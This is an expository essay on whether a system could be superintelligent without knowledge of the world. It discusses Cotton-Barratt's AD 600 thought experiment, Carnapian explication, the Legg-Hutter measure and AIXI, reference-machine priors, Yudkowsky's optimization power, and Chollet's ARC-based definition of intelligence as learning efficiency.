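# Whether a system could be superintelligent without knowing about the world

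## What is being asked, and the terms needed

Superintelligence usually means intelligence far beyond that of humans in nearly all domains of interest. World knowledge means knowledge of facts about our actual world that could have been otherwise, such as the course of the Danube or the existence of bacteria. It excludes logic and mathematics, whose truths hold however the world happens to be. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether a system could be superintelligent without world knowledge, partly because they hold different views about minds and machines and partly because they mean different things by "intelligence".

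### A genius with the knowledge of AD 600

Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence*, imagines a machine that does better than any human on a broad range of cognitive tests, perhaps at the level of an IQ of 300. (IQ scores only rank people relative to each other, so 300 here means "far beyond anyone".) But the machine knows only what people knew about the world in the year 600, so it knows nothing of germs, electric current or the periodic table. It might rebuild calculus in an afternoon by reasoning alone, but it would need information from the world to learn that a certain mould kills bacteria.

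One version of the machine starts afresh at each session, as language models typically do. The other keeps memories and adds its conclusions to what it knows, so its knowledge may soon go beyond that of the year 600. Cotton-Barratt considers the case conceivable but unrealistic, and pairs it with the opposite case, a system that reasons about as well as the best language models of early 2025 but has the library of a civilization a few hundred years ahead of ours.

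Whether the AD 600 genius is superintelligent depends on what intelligence means. Someone who thinks of intelligence as what a person brings to an unfamiliar problem will say yes. Someone who judges it by performance on particular tasks will say no, because the genius would do worse than an ordinary professional at diagnosing a fever or designing a power station. Nick Bostrom's definition, on which a superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, favours the second answer, at least until the genius has caught up. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) discusses a category that seems to fit the genius better, the philosopher Susan Schneider's "savant" systems, which are superhuman at some things and far below human ability at others.

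In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems by reasoning, from crystallized intelligence, which relies on stored knowledge and practised skill. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) gives vocabulary tasks as an example of crystallized ability, and notes that this ability increases with age while fluid ability declines.

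Cotton-Barratt adapts the pair to machines. A system's crystallized intelligence is its performance when it uses very little computation, such as a single pass through a neural network. Its fluid intelligence is the improvement over that baseline when it uses its full capacity for thought. Let P(K, t) be the performance of a system with knowledge K and capacity for thought t. Crystallized intelligence is then P(K, small), and fluid intelligence is P(K, full) − P(K, small). The AD 600 genius can consistently be described as having a poor K and an enormous difference between the two values. But both values depend on K, so nobody can measure the difference without first specifying what the system knows.

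One word is usually enough for both abilities in humans because people who have one tend to have the other. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, an essay on whether "intelligence" is a coherent concept, compares the word with "strength". Age, hormones and training affect all of a person's muscles, so people with strong arms mostly have strong legs, and "strong" is a useful word even though it covers many muscles. The AD 600 genius is more like a man with a weightlifter's arms who cannot stand up, and ordinary usage doesn't settle whether to call the genius intelligent.

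Some disagreement about the genius is therefore only about the word "superintelligent". In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. In an example he takes from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Onlookers agree about every movement but argue over whether the man "goes round" the squirrel. Similarly, two people are having a verbal dispute if they agree on what the AD 600 genius could do on its first day and how long it would need to learn chemistry, but disagree about whether it is "superintelligent". If they disagree about how long the chemistry would take, their disagreement is real. Chalmers adds that words sometimes matter in practice, as when somebody has to decide whether a person has broken a law. A statute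 that restricted "superintelligent" systems would make it matter whether the word applied to the genius.

### Coherence, existence and threat

People who ask whether such a system is possible may be asking any of three questions. The coherence question is whether the description contradicts itself, as "married bachelor" does. The existence question is whether anyone could build such a system, given the physics of our world and the methods and data that engineers have. The threat question is whether it could do serious harm if it existed.

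If the description "superintelligent but ignorant" were contradictory, there would be nothing to build or to fear. Showing that it is coherent would still leave almost everything else open, including whether such a system could exist. A horse the size of a mountain involves no contradiction, but biology rules it out. Cotton-Barratt grants that the genius is conceivable but doubts that it would exist. He argues that working everything out from first principles is much less efficient than using stored knowledge, and that the first transformative superintelligent systems almost certainly could not spare the resources to do it. Someone could accept that argument and still hold that the description is coherent.

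Being dangerous is even less closely tied to the definition of superintelligence. Patel (2026), in *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it is instead skill with abstract concepts, then the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, since physicists do not run the world. Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust that lead large numbers of people to cooperate. If he is right, a system might be brilliant and fairly harmless, but testing his view requires evidence about how power works. Something can also be dangerous without being intelligent, since a virus has no intelligence and can kill millions.

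### What the system lacks

"Without world knowledge" can mean at least three things, and arguments that succeed against one of them often fail against another.

Taken most strictly, "without knowing about the world" means having no facts and no prior. A prior is the set of assumptions a learner has before it sees any data. Without one, a learner has no reason to generalize beyond the data it has seen. After 2, 4, 6, for example, 8 is no better a guess than 7 or a million.

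A less extreme system has a prior but no facts. The standard theoretical example is AIXI, an uncomputable ideal agent that starts with no data. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests for fluid intelligence, applies a similar idea in practice. Its designers meant people to solve the puzzles without specialized knowledge, using only what *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the tests, describes as core knowledge priors: object permanence, goal-directedness, basic geometry and a sense of number. Even these very general assumptions can be false. Objects in our world go on existing when nobody is looking at them, but some video games delete whatever leaves the screen. A learner that assumes object permanence therefore already has a little world knowledge, as defined above. The distinction between a prior and a fact is blurred, because a prior that suits our world well contains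 information about it.

The loosest sense covers systems whose facts lag far behind those of humans today. Here, a knowledge-poor system is one that lacks most of the world knowledge an educated adult has, however well it reasons. The AD 600 genius is knowledge-poor, but it still knows what people knew then, including how to speak a language and that fire burns, seeds grow, and rulers respond to flattery. A proof that no mind can reason from nothing would not rule out this genius, though it is easy to mistake such a proof for a refutation of the whole idea.

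### Which system

The word "system" is also ambiguous. It may refer to a learning algorithm, the procedure that turns data into ability, before it has been given any data. It may refer to the trained model that the algorithm produces from data. Or it may refer to that model in deployment, with access to documents, search tools or instruments.

AlphaZero, a program for Go, chess and shogi, shows why it matters whether "system" means a learning algorithm or a trained model. Its makers gave it the rules but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself. The learning algorithm started with no knowledge of chess beyond the rules, but the trained network acquired implicit concepts about the game, some of which match human ones and some of which are new. So "AlphaZero needed no chess knowledge" is true of the algorithm, and "AlphaZero has enormous chess knowledge" is true of the trained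 network. Similarly, someone who says a superintelligence need not know anything may be thinking of an algorithm, while someone who disagrees may be thinking of a trained model.

Cotton-Barratt counts any data that a system can consult while it runs as part of its crystallized knowledge, and compares such data to a book in a person's hands. By that standard, an AD 600 genius with access to a modern library has modern knowledge even before it reads a page, so keeping it ignorant would require withholding the library.

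### What makes a definition good

We can make the AD 600 genius superintelligent by defining the word to include it. A stipulative definition gives a term a meaning without any commitment to how people have used the term before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of "raimex", an invented word stipulated to mean a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Raimexes are then certainly rational, but we have learned nothing about any actual creature. Similarly, if "superintelligent" means "far better than any human at new problems", the genius certainly qualifies, though it certainly fails if we add "and better informed than any human". Since stipulation can easily make it coherent to call the genius superintelligent, the question still worth arguing about is whether a definition that includes the genius is a good one.

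The philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed a method for such arguments called explication, in which one replaces a vague concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum. His example was "fish". Everyday usage once counted whales as fish, but zoologists found a concept that excluded them more useful. Carnap thought one should ask whether a replacement is satisfactory, and more satisfactory than its rivals, because it makes little sense to ask whether it is right or wrong.

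Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies Carnap's four criteria to six definitions of intelligence. First, a definition should be similar to ordinary use, so that people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would fail this criterion, because running time, though easy to measure, has nothing to do with what anyone meant by the word. Second, the definition should be exact. Chen faults the Cambridge Dictionary for defining intelligence partly as the ability to "understand and learn well", since "understand" is as unclear as "intelligence" and "learn well" may mean one thing for a person and another for a machine. Third, it should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant useful for stating general laws. Chen turns this into two practical checks: whether researchers have the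 resources to test for the property, and whether a system that does better in the test also tends to do better in similar situations outside it. Fourth, the definition should be simple, though for Carnap this mattered mainly when rival concepts were about equally fruitful.

Chen is stricter than Carnap. He calls a definition inadequate if it falls badly short on any of the four, whereas Carnap, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, did not offer them as necessary or sufficient conditions. The difference matters for the AD 600 case because similarity to ordinary use supports both answers. As Chen observes, people tend to call fast learners, rather than walking encyclopedias, gifted, which favours the genius. But hardly anyone would call a doctor superintelligent if the doctor had never heard of infection.

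Fruitfulness depends on what the concept is for. An engineer comparing learning algorithms has reason to leave knowledge out, since otherwise the company with the most data would win every comparison, while a hospital considering whether to entrust its patients to a machine has reason to include it. Carnapian explication allows both, because one concept can have different explicata for different purposes. There may even be more than one concept to explicate. Carnap concluded that people used "probability" both for the support that evidence gives a hypothesis and for long-run frequency, and that no broader concept covered the two. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly claim that fluid and crystallized abilities differ so much in kind that any way of weighing them on a single scale of intelligence is arbitrary. If so, there may be no answer to how intelligent the AD 600 genius is overall, only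 a list of what it does well and badly.

Peter Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is imprecise, and disappear once somebody states them clearly. Each seems partly right about the AD 600 genius. A clear choice of words seems enough to remove the puzzle over whether to call it superintelligent, but it would not settle whether anyone could build it or whether it would be dangerous.

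There are four competing positions on the definition. If intelligence is success at reaching goals across many environments, the genius can qualify despite its ignorance, provided that it learns what it needs quickly enough to succeed in most of them. If intelligence is speed of learning, the genius's initial ignorance does not count against it. If intelligence includes knowledge, the genius falls short until it has had an education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes this position, setting the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Finally, *The Futility of Intelligence* removes the word from sentences to test whether their meaning changes, and suggests that it adds nothing. If that is right, one should name the tasks the genius can perform, and under what conditions, instead of asking whether it is superintelligent.

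## Intelligence as success across many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this statement into a formula that gives any agent, whether a person, a dog or a program, a single score. The formula has no separate term for what the agent knows, and the agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, starts with no data. By this measure, AIXI is a clear case of a superintelligence that knows nothing about our world.

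### The Legg-Hutter measure

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent is a player who guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and the environment is the coin-tossing apparatus. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. Legg and Hutter use rewards because many agents cannot understand an explanation of what they are supposed to do, which is also why people train dogs with treats.

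An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, or more exactly a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
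- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

The Kolmogorov complexity, K, of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. An irregular string of the same length usually can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself. In the formula, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a K of 10 has a weight of 1/1024 and one with a K of 11 has a weight of 1/2048.

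The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose weights that favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. People use this principle when they continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, even though the expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and gives 58 for k = 5.

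Legg and Hutter think an agent can be intelligent even though following Occam's razor sometimes leads it to the wrong answer. In their example, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" earns the player the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "yes", but this time the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might have said "no" and lived. Legg and Hutter still consider "yes" the most intelligent answer given what the player knew. Their formula also favors "yes" on average, because it gives less weight to games that take more bits to describe, and a game with a hidden exception in round thirteen takes more bits than the same game without one.

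### AIXI

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, and he and Legg later derived the measure's formula from a ranking of agents that reflects AIXI's equations and puts AIXI first. In each cycle, AIXI predicts, plans, acts and updates. Suppose that it is playing the coin game and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that there are only two hypotheses. The first, that the coins are fair, has a K of 3, and the second, that both always land heads, has a K of 4 (both values are invented). Their weights are 1/8 and 1/16, so AIXI starts by giving them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

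It predicts by averaging over the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. Fair coins give two heads a quarter of the time and the other coins always give two heads, so the probability of two heads is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/2. The probability of one head is 1/3, and the probability of no heads is 1/6.

Planning is easy here because guesses don't affect later tosses, so AIXI only has to pick the most likely result. Usually it has to look further ahead. In another of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent can spend a turn resting at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or spend it climbing for no reward and then slide down on the next turn for a reward sixteen times as large. An agent that considers only the next reward will never climb. AIXI considers every possible sequence of actions and responses and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

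It therefore guesses two heads. If two heads appear, it updates the probabilities to 2/3 for "always heads" and 1/3 for "fair", because "always heads" predicted this result with certainty and "fair" gave it a probability of only 1/4. Exactly one head would have reduced the probability of "always heads" to zero. The next cycle begins with the new probabilities. The real AIXI does this with every computable environment at once.

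Before its first observation, AIXI has only its prior. It has no information about the Danube or bacteria, and it doesn't know whether it is in a three-dimensional world or a game of noughts and crosses. Yet its score is already the maximum, because V(π, μ) includes all the reward the agent will collect, most of it after the agent has had a chance to learn. The score measures the agent's whole rule for responding to experience, and that rule doesn't change as the agent learns. Since the score is already the maximum, giving AIXI true beliefs about our world at the start couldn't raise it. Any gain in our world would be offset by losses in worlds where those beliefs are false.

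So if the definition is right, "superintelligent but ignorant of the world" is not a contradiction. But no one can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment, and even if one could, AIXI's planning would take an impossible amount of computation. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the score is computable only in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build. By Carnap's criteria, then, the definition is very exact but rather weak on fruitfulness, at least as Chen understands it.

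*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, points out that AIXI is a learning algorithm. It should therefore be compared with a language model's architecture and training procedure, not with the trained model. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has received the same training data. After AIXI has spent a while in a world like ours, it knows a great deal about that world, since it could hardly collect much reward otherwise. So the fact that AIXI starts with no knowledge doesn't show that a trained model could be superintelligent and still know nothing.

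### An ignorant learner and a well-informed specialist

Genewein and colleagues also explain that AIXI is not the best agent in every environment. No other agent has a higher weighted average score, but many do better in some environments. A toy example with invented numbers shows how an agent that starts out ignorant can score higher on average than a knowledgeable one and still do worse in our world. The example has three environments, one of which, "Earth", represents our world. A specialist starts with detailed knowledge of Earth and applies it in every environment. A learner starts with no facts and learns as it goes.

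| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 2 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Maze | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Earth | 4 | 1/16 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The specialist's total is 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0625 = 0.1375. The learner's is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35, more than twice as much, although the specialist scores higher on Earth.

Legg and Hutter welcome results of this kind. They argue that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess superbly and did nothing else, would score below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well and usually repeats the best one. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rebuilt it. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well people would score, because much of the human brain is specialized for information from the human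 senses.

The toy example gives Earth far too much weight. A description of a world with oceans, immune systems and tax law would presumably take an enormous number of bits, and each bit halves the weight, so almost all of an agent's score comes from environments much simpler than ours. A critic can reasonably object that people who ask whether a machine is superintelligent want to know how it would do on Earth. Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the measure to tasks of current and future human interest. They warn that a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal, but one could also keep all the environments and give more weight to the ones people care about. In the toy example, the specialist overtakes the learner once Earth has more than three times the combined weight of the coin game and the maze. Someone who cares mainly about Earth will therefore rank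 the specialist first, even if they agree with Legg and Hutter about how both agents would behave in every environment.

### Whether the prior contains knowledge

AIXI starts without facts but with a prior, and a prior can contain world knowledge, such as the assumption of object permanence in the ARC-AGI puzzles. AIXI's prior favors simple environments. If that preference is knowledge about our world, then AIXI does not start entirely ignorant of it.

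The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made well known in the 1990s, give a reason to suspect this. Roughly, they imply that if every possible problem counts equally, no method of learning or search does better on average than any other. Suppose a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and has to guess the third. Any rule it follows will be right about four of the eight possible sequences and wrong about the other four, because each opening pair is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another. The learner can beat chance only if some sequences are likelier than others and its prior favours the likelier ones.

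*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves something similar for agents. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy meets this definition, including doing nothing. For any policy and any rival, the two choose different actions in some situation, and some computable environment leads up to that situation and then gives the policy full reward forever and the rival none. Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore does not set AIXI apart from any other policy.

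Defenders of AIXI can reply that the Legg-Hutter measure doesn't weight all problems equally, so the no-free-lunch theorems do not apply to it. This is correct, but the weights still need a justification. Legg and Hutter list Occam's razor among "good prior assumptions about the world". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their idea of judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Genewein and colleagues maintain that the prior is not arbitrary but follows from first principles in the mathematics of information.

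Simple patterns might usually have broken down in our world, so the claim that they usually hold is world knowledge by the definition in use. But it is very little knowledge, because AIXI's prior gives some probability to every computable environment, and an agent in a completely different universe could start with the same prior. The claim that AIXI knows nothing should mean that it has no facts, since it would be helpless without a prior.

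The choice of programming language can also build in knowledge. K is the length of the shortest program on a particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of the interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs. Someone could design a machine on which a one-bit program describes Earth in full detail, and an AIXI that used this machine would expect Earth from the start. But the interpreter would then have to contain the description of Earth. Making an environment 2^c times as probable requires an interpreter of roughly c bits or more, so a short interpreter can contain few facts.

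Unfortunately, a few bits can do a lot of damage. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy. They start with an ordinary prior and add a large probability that the agent is in a world just like the others, except that any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever, which they call hell. As long as AIXI obeys, everything it sees is equally likely with or without the threat, so it never gets evidence against the threat. Leike and Hutter set the prior so that AIXI believes in the threat with probability 1/(1 + ε), where ε is the expected reward below which AIXI will risk disobeying. If ε is 0.01, the expected reward from disobeying is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, so AIXI obeys whenever it expects the policy to bring more than 0.01.

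If the policy is to predict every third binary digit correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI will follow it and do worse than someone guessing by coin toss. Leike and Hutter prove that an unlucky prior can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible on the measure that uses the original machine. Conversely, a suitable choice of machine for the measure makes doing nothing score almost as high as any policy can. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that prevents a resource-limited version of AIXI from taking any action.

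Changing the machine can reverse the ranking in the toy example too. If K is 4 for the coin game, 5 for the maze and 1 for Earth, the specialist scores about 0.52 and the learner about 0.48.

One reply is that nobody would choose such strange machines. Legg and Hutter expect switching between simple reference machines to make only a minor difference to highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one by comparing how easily each machine can simulate the others, but proved that his method gives no answer. One could require a machine to have a short interpreter, but the interpreter's length depends on which machine it is written for, so one would still have to choose that machine. The requirement also might not exclude dogmatic priors, since a dogmatic machine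 that enforces a simple policy need not have a much longer interpreter.

Another reply is to make the agent explore more. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Thompson sampling can alleviate the problem. An agent that uses it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, so sooner or later it will disobey the dogma and discover that nothing terrible happens. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent, BayesExp, whose performance approaches the best possible on average whatever the machine, but it has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In a world with real traps, such an agent may enter one and from then on do only as well as is possible inside it.

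AIXI is still coherent, since for any reference machine, the AIXI that uses it gets the highest score on the measure that uses the same machine. But Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence, and the claim that an agent without facts is maximally intelligent also has to be relative to the reference machine.

### Intelligence and power

Patel's remark about Stalin is an objection to defining intelligence by success at all. He had offered such a definition himself, and somebody replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel decided that he had mistakenly defined power instead of intelligence. He thinks games like Diplomacy and Go mislead us about power because their designers meant them to reward strategic reasoning. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure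 steam engine and died in poverty, though having many people like him helped Britain acquire an empire.

The objection works against the informal definition but not against the formula, in which every agent faces the same environments and has the same actions available in each. Stalin's army and secret police are part of the environment, so a fair comparison would test how other people did in Stalin's position, and how Stalin did as a clerk in Omsk. Patel would probably not disagree, since he says that Trump's power does not come from his brain considered in isolation.

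The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reached a similar answer. In *Optimization* (2008), he measures how strongly a process steers the world towards what it prefers. He counts the possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the process's own preferences, as the one it achieved, divides by the number of all possible outcomes, and expresses the result in bits. A process that hits a one-in-a-million target has exerted about 20 bits of optimization power. A dictator with vast resources may exert many bits, so in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008) Yudkowsky defines intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into the system. He considers evolution stupid because it needed billions of years and a planet full of organisms, even though it produced the butterfly, which human engineers cannot do.

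The economist Robin Hanson replied that simply dividing by resources makes little sense. Economists ask how output changes when one input changes and the others stay the same, and doubling an input seldom doubles the output. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) concedes that the division was "handwaving". He writes there that he would rather compare systems with the same resources, even if this yields only a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked. For example, no division is needed to see that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and as many experiments as evolution had would produce far better designs than evolution did.

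Legg and Hutter do not want to hold every resource equal. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would be as intelligent as a human, and that its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent. They would also call a machine intelligent if its abilities came from an enormously powerful new kind of computer. In their formula, every agent has the same armies and money because these are outside the agent, but its brain or processor can be any size.

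### Whether knowledge is a resource

Knowledge could count as a resource, like an army, or as part of intelligence. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* raises this difficulty by imagining a person with the same genes growing up in the early 1900s and today. The modern one could achieve far more because of what other people had discovered in the meantime. The commenter adds that with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet he might be able to build a motor vehicle, but on a desert island he would be lucky to produce a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky answered that this was one reason he wrote about "optimization processes" rather than individual optimizers. Building a nuclear power station, for example, takes an economy and a history of science.

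This answer is reasonable for power stations, but it doesn't tell us how to rate the AD 600 genius. Yudkowsky later saw a version of the problem in his own work. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he asks how many resources he has used if he writes an essay by drawing on a thousand memories.

A reader's comment on that essay suggests that something is a resource if it can be used for several goals and using it for one makes it unavailable for the others. Money, time and computing power meet this criterion, but the germ theory of disease does not, because a doctor who uses it on one patient can still use it on the next. Knowledge would then be part of the agent, like a surgeon's manual skill, and lacking it would count against the genius's intelligence. But Yudkowsky's alternative was to count the earlier optimization that went into a system, and the germ theory took a lot of it. Many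 people worked for a long time to establish the theory, so crediting a doctor's intelligence with their discoveries is a little like crediting Stalin's intelligence with the Red Army.

The Legg-Hutter formula counts facts in an agent's memory as part of the agent, so they raise its score wherever they bring reward. It counts facts in a library as part of the environment, where they are available to every agent that can read. Legg and Hutter accept that an absurdly large table of stored answers would be highly intelligent if it did well in enough environments. Their measure therefore doesn't separate reasoning from knowledge. AIXI's ignorance hardly affects its score because the formula gives each particular world so little weight that knowing about it in advance makes little difference.

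The genius's ranking therefore depends on how we treat prior knowledge and which environments we test. If knowledge counts as part of the agent and only performance in our world matters, an ordinary doctor is better at medicine than the genius until the genius catches up. If knowledge counts as part of the agent but the test covers all computable environments, the genius may well be far ahead of everyone, because knowing modern medicine is useless in nearly all of them. If everyone has to start with the same knowledge, the genius wins in our world too, provided it reasons as well as described.

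Genewein and colleagues hold knowledge equal by comparing a trained model with an AIXI that has seen the same data. They add that a specialized algorithm might still win on a narrow set of tests, but that AIXI is certain to overtake it eventually as the tests become more general. Equal knowledge seems the fairest basis for comparing two learning algorithms, but the comparison also requires choosing how much knowledge to give them. Suppose one system performs very well with ten examples and only slightly better with ten million, while another performs badly with ten and superbly with ten million. Each is better at one level of knowledge, so Yudkowsky's partial ordering would not rank either above the other.

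## Intelligence as speed of learning

Two learners are easier to compare if we fix the skill they must reach, rather than the knowledge they start with, and measure how much information each needs to reach it. François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, used this idea to define intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Under his definition, intelligence is how efficiently a system learns, so a system can know very little and still be highly intelligent.

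### Chollet's formula

Chollet argues that skill by itself is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can buy it. They can write their own knowledge of a task into a program, or they can train the program on so many examples that the test contains hardly anything new. Either way, the program may be helpless when the task changes. A measure of intelligence therefore has to take account of what the system started with and what it has seen since. In simplified form, each task contributes to a system's score

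(skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience).

- Skill is how well the system performs once its training is over.
- Generalization difficulty, a number from 0 to 1, is how far the test departs from the training.
- Priors are the information relevant to the task that the system has before training.
- Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during training and did not already have.

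The full formula averages this quotient over the system's possible courses of training, weights each task by how much people value skill at it, and averages again over a chosen range of tasks. Chollet wants the range to be tasks that matter to humans. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale because he thinks human tasks are the only ones we can meaningfully assess at present.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with a program that learns to label points on a line. It is given two examples, −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are "true", but this rule fails on the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is also "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, since −0.1 is 0.25 away from 0.15 and 0.65 away from −0.75. If the simplest rule had passed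 the test, the generalization difficulty would have been zero and the task would have added nothing to any system's score. Legg and Hutter treat following Occam's razor as a mark of intelligence, whereas Chollet thinks that preparing for surprises often takes more than the simplest explanation of past data.

Suppose two systems both start with priors of 10 and reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. The first needs 100 units of experience, so it scores (0.9 × 0.5)/(10 + 100), or about 0.0041. The second needs only 10 units, so it scores (0.9 × 0.5)/(10 + 10), or 0.0225. The second system counts as 5.5 times as intelligent, even though both end up with the same skill.

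The units here are invented. In the full formula, a system's priors are the fraction of the shortest adequate program for the task that the system already supplies before training. If that program is 1,000 bits long and the system supplies 200 of them, its priors are 0.2. Experience is measured on the same scale. Like the Legg-Hutter score, these quantities rest on Kolmogorov complexity, so researchers could only approximate them. Knowledge unrelated to the task barely lowers a system's score, so a system learning chess gets no credit for knowing no geography.

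Relevant knowledge does lower the score, which helps the AD 600 genius. Suppose the genius and a modern doctor both have to learn to treat a newly discovered disease. The genius starts with priors of 1 and needs 30 units of experience, while the doctor starts with priors of 60 and needs 10. With the same skill and difficulty as before, the genius scores 0.45/31 and the doctor 0.45/70, or about 0.0145 and 0.0064. The doctor learns the treatment from a third of the experience, yet the genius counts as more than twice as intelligent. The full formula would widen the gap, because it also lowers the difficulty of a task for a system that already knows much of the answer.

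Chollet wants a definition that helps researchers build more flexible machines, and he does not claim that his is the only true one. In Carnap's terms, he is arguing from the definition's fruitfulness.

### A mind that starts from nothing

If a system has no priors and no experience, the simplified formula divides by zero. With no information about the task, the system's skill would presumably be zero too, which makes the result undefined rather than infinite. The full formula handles this case better because it counts only training that brings the system up to the required skill, so a system that never reaches that skill adds nothing to its score.

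Experience would not help a blank mind, which would have no prior to learn with. Chollet, citing the no-free-lunch theorems, describes human priors as the source of our ability to generalize. Under his definition, therefore, a system could be superintelligent without knowing any facts, but it would need a prior.

He also distinguishes between assumptions about the world, such as that objects persist, and assumptions about how to learn, such as that information comes in modules and hierarchies. In Chollet's view, a fair test should allow for the first kind, but the second is part of intelligence itself. He admits that the boundary is subjective, since one could describe the brain's navigation system either as knowledge of space or as a specialized way of learning. How much a system knows before it starts learning therefore depends partly on what we count as knowledge. The formula treats any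 relevant information in the untrained system as a prior, whichever kind it is.

### The ARC puzzles

Measuring priors exactly is impractical, so Chollet recommends comparing only systems whose priors are similar. The original version of his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is designed to allow such comparisons. Each task shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns each input grid into its output grid. In one task, the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and has at most three attempts to construct the output exactly, including its height and width. Every task has a different rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the 600 evaluation tasks private so that developers could not prepare their programs for them.

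The tasks use no words, arrows or other symbols that people have to learn. They assume only the core knowledge priors, which some developmental psychologists think are innate. Chollet adds that this kind of test is unsuitable for AI systems with more extensive priors, because their results would not be comparable with human results.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version of the test, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to try things, work out what counts as success, and then carry out a plan. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier report from the foundation that runs the tests, equates using actions efficiently with learning efficiently.

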